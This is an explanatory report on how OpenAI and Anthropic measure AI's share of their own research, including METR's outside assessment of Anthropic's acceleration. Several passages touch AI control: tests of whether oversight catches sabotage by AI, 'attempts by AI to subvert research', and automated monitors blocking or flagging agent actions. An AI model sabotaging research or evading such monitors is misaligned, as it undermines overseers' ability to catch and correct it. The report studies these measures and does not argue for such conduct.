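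Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI, because investors have been eager to put money into it. American authorities have acted against some false claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which had claimed that its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders, but most orders still needed a person's help. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand.

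All these claims were specific enough to check. A company that says only that AI is "transforming" its business runs much less risk, because nobody can show that the statement is false. Fines may deter some lies without getting companies to disclose much more, and might even encourage them to be vague.

When they talk to customers and staff, companies instead have an incentive to play down their use of AI. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Brookings, and people generally prefer to deal with a person on important decisions. A bank might tell shareholders that AI handles most of its loan applications but tell borrowers only that applying is now faster. Counting mentions of AI in company filings will therefore tend to overestimate how much companies use it, while relying on what they tell customers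 will tend to underestimate it.

### The case for wider disclosure

A public register can name individual organisations, which the Census Bureau is not allowed to do. A job applicant who suspects that a hiring program discriminates needs to know whether the employer uses AI and for what, and it doesn't help her to know that about a quarter of businesses use it.

Reporting takes time, though, and detailed reports may not be very useful. The firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't know whether they used AI would have to investigate or guess to tell New York State how often and for how long they use each system. US federal agencies have dedicated AI officers and still left many required fields blank. Organisations would probably provide more useful information on a short form that they can fill in accurately.

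Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing how a system works but a weak one to publishing that it exists, because a competitor gains little from learning that a supermarket uses a popular hiring program. Connecticut has found a sensible compromise for the notices that employers must give applicants and staff from October 2027. The notice must name the product, its purpose and the kinds of personal data it analyses. An employer can withhold trade secrets but must say so and explain why, according to National Law Review's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* (2026). Security is a better reason for secrecy in some public services, since a detailed description of a system could help someone attack it.

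Notices to individuals have a different weakness, which is that people may not read them. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the law's definition of AI is broad enough to include features in ordinary office software, and draft rules would require a notice every year. If almost every employer sends one, employees will learn little from it. Applicants who read a notice may still have no real alternative if they need the job. A journalist or researcher can search a central register on behalf of all applicants, so it doesn't depend on each applicant reading a notice. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a register for audits of hiring tools, with a standard format and a rule that old audits stay available.

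Requiring answers from employers who think the law doesn't apply to them would help even more. New York City could require every large employer to state in a public register whether it uses software to score applicants, and whether it considers that software exempt. A missing entry would be a visible violation, and the city could punish false entries. But New York State already asks about automation on its layoff form, and no employer has cited AI. Inspectors would still have to check some answers against the software employers use.

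## What AI companies publish about automating their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how much AI does in their own research. OpenAI reported that its AI agents worked 3.1 days for every day its research staff worked. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors.) Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Both companies chose their own measures, collected the data themselves and had AI models make some of the judgements. The figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much it speeds up the research.

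### Share of code written by AI

The simplest published measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025.

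Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. The Decoder used the higher figure in its headline about the essay. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing system misses some of the code Claude wrote, and because the remaining lines include code that ordinary software generated.

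A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that people write less code than before. Suppose a team still writes 100 lines a day by hand, as it did before using AI, and an AI model adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is then 80%, but the model has taken over none of the old work.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024. The true figure is lower if Claude's share was well above 80%, and ordinary software produced some of the lines Claude didn't write. Still, much of Claude's code must have been in addition to what people used to write. Anthropic mentions fixes and exploratory tools that its staff would never have got round to without AI.

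Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. An AI model might write fifty lines where a good programmer would write ten. The company adds that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one reason to pad the code, but the model may still write more lines than necessary.

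### Spending and working time at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The dollar figures are what a customer would have paid for the same use. Fortune (2026) described them as computing costs, but OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges. The figures can also rise without more work getting done, because researchers may switch to a more expensive model, and an agent that makes no progress still uses computing power. Tunguz, an investor, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median was $14 a day in late March. If he is right, the median rose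 fortyfold in under five months, and nobody claims that research output rose that much. The rise mostly shows that the typical researcher went from using agents a little to using them all day.

OpenAI also adds up the hours that agents run and converts the total into eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday, or nearly 25 hours for every eight. That is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night.

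Running time is a poor measure of work done. An agent that does a person's full day of work in ten minutes adds ten minutes to the total, while one that repeats a failed fix all night adds ten hours. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's research organisation has effectively quadrupled in size.

The post also includes evidence closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, and more computing power allows more experiments with or without agents. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. The drop in questions is useful evidence because the channel wasn't set up to measure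 AI use, though better documentation could also have caused it.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, by type of research activity. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. The small share for planning is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is weak evidence. AI could influence many plans and still produce few tokens about planning, because suggesting which experiment to run next takes one sentence, while writing a program takes thousands of tokens.

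In an appendix, OpenAI says its figures cover "most, but not all, usage" because its tools change quickly. The missing usage makes the totals too low. It could also distort the trend, because if researchers switched from an untracked tool to a tracked one, usage would appear to grow.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

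OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Researchers can easily see whether a program runs or crashes, but they may not know for months whether an agent has correctly explained an odd experimental result. The success rates therefore probably cover routine work better than the most difficult research.

OpenAI said in the same post that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions are consistent with that definition, since it allows for human direction. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

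Anthropic's essay also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI model judged these sessions too, but by a stricter standard, counting a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct Claude. Many of OpenAI's successes might fail that test, so readers can't use the two sets of figures to compare the companies' agents. Both companies' rates could rise partly because researchers learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

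Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement separately. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude's suggestion in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test shows progress from one model to the next, but not that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's.

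### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's 26% comes from its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the O*NET database describes AI research too vaguely to track automation. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

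Epoch AI divided the work at a frontier AI company into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. It then listed more than sixty tasks within these phases. One group covers watching a training run, catching problems and restoring the run to normal. Epoch AI's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task.

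| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
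| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and presents the list as a first attempt. The list describes how people do AI research today, so it would miss progress that AI systems made in an entirely different way. Some of its tasks may also disappear. For instance, AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos if they can share information directly.

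OpenAI used the six phases to sort its agents' tokens, and Anthropic used the scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three kinds of measurement, along with oversight of agents and the division of computing power.

To build the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It arranged these into a tree with 378 categories in its most detailed tier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

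By this method, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. If both figures are right, nearly all of the increase came between March and August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The rise may be less dramatic than it looks, because the index counts only work that crosses a threshold. Suppose researchers have to step in three times on each of a hundred tasks, and a better model reduces that to once. The rater might then move all hundred tasks from "collaborates" to "leads". The index would jump from 0% to 100%, even though the model had saved researchers only two short interruptions per task. Publishing the average level across all tasks alongside the 26% would show whether something like this had happened.

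The records may also overstate AI's contribution, because agents leave detailed logs while a researcher who thinks about a problem on the way home leaves no record. Anthropic could test Claude's ratings by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Even perfect ratings would describe only who does the work, not how much faster the company gets it done.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

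A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much time a company saves by speeding up part of a job:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that work. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

If a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times as fast (*p* = 0.8, *s* = 10), those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could be at most five times as fast.

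Now suppose AI affects only 26 of the 100 hours. If it did that work instantly, 74 hours would remain, and the project would be about 1.35 times as fast. A better AI could not raise that figure unless it also took on some of the other 74 hours.

Anthropic's research could still be more than 1.35 times as fast as before. Using its 26% for *p* assumes that the work Claude leads would have taken up 26% of working time before AI, but Anthropic's index starts from a list of tasks people were doing in July 2026. Some of these may be quick, and some may exist only because AI made them easy. The 1.35 limit also assumes that AI speeds up nothing else, which is clearly wrong, since Claude does large parts of most of the remaining work too. If AI made the leading 26% ten times as fast, another 64% twice as fast and the last 10% no faster, the 100 hours would shrink to about 45, and the project would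 be 2.2 times as fast. The twofold and tenfold speed-ups are invented, because Anthropic's index doesn't measure them.

The law makes other simplifying assumptions, and two of them make its estimate of the speedup too high. It assumes that steps happen one after another, but if two teams work side by side and only the faster one gets help from AI, the project finishes no sooner. It also assumes that AI creates no new work, but Anthropic reports that people now can't review code as fast as its staff and Claude produce it. A third assumption, that the job stays the same, can make the estimate too low. If AI makes experiments so quick that a researcher tries ten ideas instead of one, she may take just as long but find something much better, and the formula would show no gain.

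Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers wouldn't give the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If they prepare experiments three times as fast but the company has no additional computing power, the experiments will wait in a queue. Partly for this reason, OpenAI expects progress to be slower than its measures of agent use might suggest. Earlier in 2026, Todd similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

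Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learns to choose good research problems. Anthropic says breakthroughs are rare, and most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good reason to think AI can take over much of the work. But Anthropic also writes that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which limit how many experiments a company can run at once. If so, agents that save researchers' time will help less than its first argument suggests, unless they also find ways to learn more from the same computing power.

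That could happen, and it is the most plausible source of a large acceleration. Chan and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If the same score takes half as much computing power as a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. This would measure progress much more directly than the share of code that AI writes, though it wouldn't show whether AI or people had found the improvements.

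### Why staff estimates mislead

A company could instead ask its researchers how much faster they work. Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic sensibly limited the question to projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded extra tools and fixes they made only because they had AI.

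Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what that answer implies. If AI speeds up part of someone's job tenfold, that part must have taken up 83% of their original working time for them to become four times as fast overall. This is possible for a programmer but harder to believe of someone who spends much of the day in meetings or waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, noting that many people may not have thought carefully about the question and that METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

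The best-known evidence for this is a trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now a poor guide to how useful AI is, but its evidence about people's judgement remains relevant. The programmers knew their projects and had just finished the tasks, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong, perhaps because people notice the typing they avoid more than the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result. Anthropic's staff faced an even harder question, because they had to imagine working without tools they had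 used every day for a year or more.

METR started a follow-up with newer tools and described the first results in February 2026. Programmers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. It was also hard to time people who worked on something else while an agent ran.

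The two trials don't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong by any particular amount, because the staff used much newer models than those in the first trial and were probably better at using them. But a median of four is more useful as a sign that researchers find AI very helpful than as an input to a forecast. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

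A company could get better evidence by running its own trial. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. Skilled researchers would have to spend a lot of time on test tasks, and METR's experience suggests that some might refuse to join the group without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few organisations with the resources to run such a trial.

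### Which of the proposed measures companies report

Chan and colleagues published their fourteen measures in March 2026, a few months before these accounts appeared. The table shows how fully OpenAI and Anthropic have since covered those measures in the publications described above and in the safety documents they release with new models.

| Proposed measure | What the companies report |
|---|---|
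| AI's scores on research tasks | Reported, for example in Anthropic's essay |
| Trials of people, AI and both together | Only comparisons with a few people |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage by AI | Little about the systems they use in daily research |
| Tests for misbehaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Reported in safety documents |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given result | No regular figure |
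| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Anthropic's poll |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | General statements, no survey |
| How researchers divide their time | No figure |
| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people checked it | No such breakdown |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partial, from monitoring and incident reports |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Only the spread of spending on agents at OpenAI |
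| Division of computing between activities | Partial, for short periods |
| Computing as a share of research spending | No figure |
| What AI may do without approval | No full list |

The companies have covered AI's abilities best. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the results don't measure a speed-up of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the program was to begin with.

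Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results of this kind for marketing and recruitment, and possibly to omit weak ones. Anthropic had a further reason to want attention when it published its essay in June, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic also warned in the essay of losing control of AI and called for a way to pause its development, which may not attract investors.

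The figures on oversight are harder to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior. The blocked actions may also include many clumsy mistakes, whereas Chan and colleagues want to know about attempts to subvert research.

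A second system at Anthropic looks back over what agents have done and flags about 100,000 records a week. Other software reviews these and passes about 50, or roughly one in 2,000, to people. This may be the only practical way to oversee so many agents, but it means Anthropic relies on AI both to do much of the research and to decide which parts people should look at.

Anthropic also reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July went to safety work. Of the computing power used for research done by AI, the share was 12%. When computing helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, so the safety share may be too low. One large training run could also change a single week's percentages a lot.

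OpenAI's figures on computing power show why totals are useful. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time. The following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59%. But OpenAI's researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. An outsider who saw only the 59% figure might have thought that training had slowed sharply.

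The biggest gaps concern what people still do. Neither company reports how many hours its researchers spend checking AI's work, which important decisions AI takes part in, or what agents may do without a person's approval. Chan and colleagues consider these the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, so difficulty is a poor explanation for omitting them. A company could, for example, compile a list of permissions from its existing rules. Publishing every detail might help an attacker, but a short summary of which major actions need approval would carry little risk.

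Anthropic plans to publish its new figures regularly. OpenAI promises to keep reporting and has argued that companies should be required to report. Regular figures would be most useful if the two companies measured the same things. OpenAI could rate its research on Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic could show how its agents' work divides between the six phases. Outsiders could then see, for instance, whether the work AI leads is mostly coding at both companies, or whether AI has begun to lead the choice of experiments at one of them.

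### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other developers publish much less. Google's 50% covers new code throughout the company, which also makes maps, email and advertising software, so outsiders can learn little from it about AI research. Google has also given more specific examples. In May 2025, it reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs, had sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. This fits Amdahl's law, under which even a large improvement to a small part of a job saves little time overall.

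In January 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. The figure covers engineers throughout the company, most of whom don't develop AI models, and Meta didn't explain how it measured output.

The Chinese developer MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that its M2.5 model wrote 80% of its new code and completed 30% of all the company's tasks without help. The second figure includes work in sales, personnel and finance. MiniMax made both claims in the model's announcement, where they also served as advertising. xAI and the larger Chinese developers don't appear to publish regular figures on how much of their research AI does. If research sped up first at one of these companies, outsiders would probably have to infer it from the models it released.

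## What outside evaluators found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's research Claude leads, but not whether its models are improving faster. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Six months earlier, METR had found Anthropic's own evidence about automated research inadequate. Outsiders have trouble judging METR's evidence as well, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

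### Why the February report fell short

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The concern is that AI could speed up AI development so much that extreme capabilities appear suddenly, before anyone knows how to control them. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it is the field the company understands best.

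Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR argued in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that this survey couldn't support Anthropic's conclusion.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45%, which isn't a very low risk, would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

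Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

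METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the exchanges. Even gentle follow-up can skew a survey if only people who gave a certain kind of answer receive it. An employee who had chosen "Unlikely" by mistake would not have heard from the company.

The survey's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier of the company's safety rules, and Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey would help rule that tier in or out. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

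More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still become much faster if people only chose the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR recommended tracking more direct signs of acceleration, such as changes in how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computing power.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Outsiders can get such reassurance only about released models, and only late. METR began its review on 6 March, and by the time it published the review, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

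### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR's next assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR saw far more inside Anthropic than a survey would show. According to its summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, its data included test scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in training, headcount, computing power by area and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

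Anthropic limited the interviews to agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic experts on measuring acceleration met frequently with METR's staff, collected data for them and commented on their analysis. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also meant that METR depended on Anthropic employees to explain the company's data.

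METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story. METR still has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it can't do this work unless they invite it.

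METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could remove any information that wasn't already public.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. As a hypothetical example, if a company's best score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points the following year, the new rate would be 1.9 times the old one.

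METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is well above 1, which is strong evidence that scores on this index rose faster than before. Anthropic's models appear to have gained as much on tests in the past year as they did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

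Faster-rising scores don't prove that the models' general capabilities improved at the same rate. METR's overall conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", such as fixing a program when a test can check the fix. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Team members also disagreed with each other about the evidence.

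METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. One is that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily than on, say, choosing a good research question, so the index may rise faster than general ability.

Anthropic may also have improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. In that case, a normal rate afterwards would look like an acceleration. For example, if the normal rate were 15 points a year and Anthropic had managed only 10, reaching the normal rate would produce a ratio of 1.5.

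The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a full-year average would partly hide. It also notes that AECI has sometimes grown less than models' real-world effects.

Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use, may illustrate that last problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI than Mythos 5, an earlier model, which he equates with about a month of progress. But it did much better than Mythos 5 on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many general skills because it had a narrower purpose in mind. If he is right, a general index will understate progress in the models that matter most for automating research.

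### What the unreleased models changed

Outsiders already had published estimates of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5 in September. The one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

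The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of error. The unreleased models matter more because they help show whether the acceleration has lasted. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept improving at its old rate. A single jump might come from one unusually successful training run and wouldn't mean next year's progress will also be fast. But if later models continue along the steeper line, one jump can't explain the trend.

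METR could see three such models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Mowshowitz thinks the one-jump explanation no longer works once the chart includes these models. But they come at the end of a short period, where a few scores strongly affect the slope of a line. Another year of models would make the estimate much firmer.

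Well-informed people had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising because new ideas tend to get harder to find and progress depends heavily on more computing power. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because its staff didn't start out expecting it.

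### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now progresses at twice its old rate, without AI it would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't responsible. Anthropic uses more computing power than it did a year ago, but it was also adding computing power before October 2025, so the old rate of progress already includes the effect of steady growth. Computing power could explain the extra progress only if it had grown faster than before.

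In the edited podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says METR also considered whether a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough had caused the acceleration. Any of these may have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. This makes sense for a single breakthrough, which would raise scores once and then leave them rising at about the old rate. Hiring is harder to dismiss because new employees keep contributing. METR saw figures on headcount and on which employees had contributed to progress, so it could examine this possibility much better than its readers can.

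METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% therefore describes only October 2026, and applying it to all of Anthropic's extra progress since October 2025 would probably overstate AI's contribution.

METR also considered informal Slack polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

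The figures of 12 and 2 can both be true. By Amdahl's law, a company where most employees finish their own tasks in a twelfth of the time could still progress only twice as fast if everyone then waits for the same experiments. But many different self-reports would be compatible with a doubling, so the polls do little to confirm it.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and contributes much less when it works entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

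METR found no evidence that limits on ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it received more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Readers can follow METR's method for the 1.9 figure and compare the scores of released models with results from other tests, but they can't independently test Models 2, 3 and 4. They are even less able to check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Public evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster better than it supports the claim that AI is the main cause.

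### The two versions of the August report

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, covering the models it had on 15 July. It also gave METR a private version. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor matters because Anthropic has tied a commitment to it. Rodriguez describes a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

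*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private version's numbers, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times for one of the company's leading indicators.

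KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, since its estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2 and the company had reasons to think the true figure was lower. But the sentence would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so a reader couldn't have known from it that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed its own threshold.

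Trade secrecy doesn't explain this omission very well. Writing "close to 2, and possibly above it" would not have told a competitor how Anthropic had become faster. METR published the 1.97 figure in November, after Anthropic had the chance to redact any non-public information, so the company evidently didn't consider it too sensitive by then.

In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't presenting its official position, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. The two judgements refer to different dates, and models are improving quickly enough for a few months to matter.

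METR's estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, AI alone would fall slightly short of a factor of 2, but the total could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A company in that position would do better to prepare as if it had crossed the threshold than to wait for a more exact number.

### The dispute over redaction

METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

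Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR's warning also suggests that if the people who know the data best can't agree on how to read it, another competent team might have arrived at a different number. Even readers who fully trust METR's honesty may not know how much its conclusion depends on how it interpreted the data.

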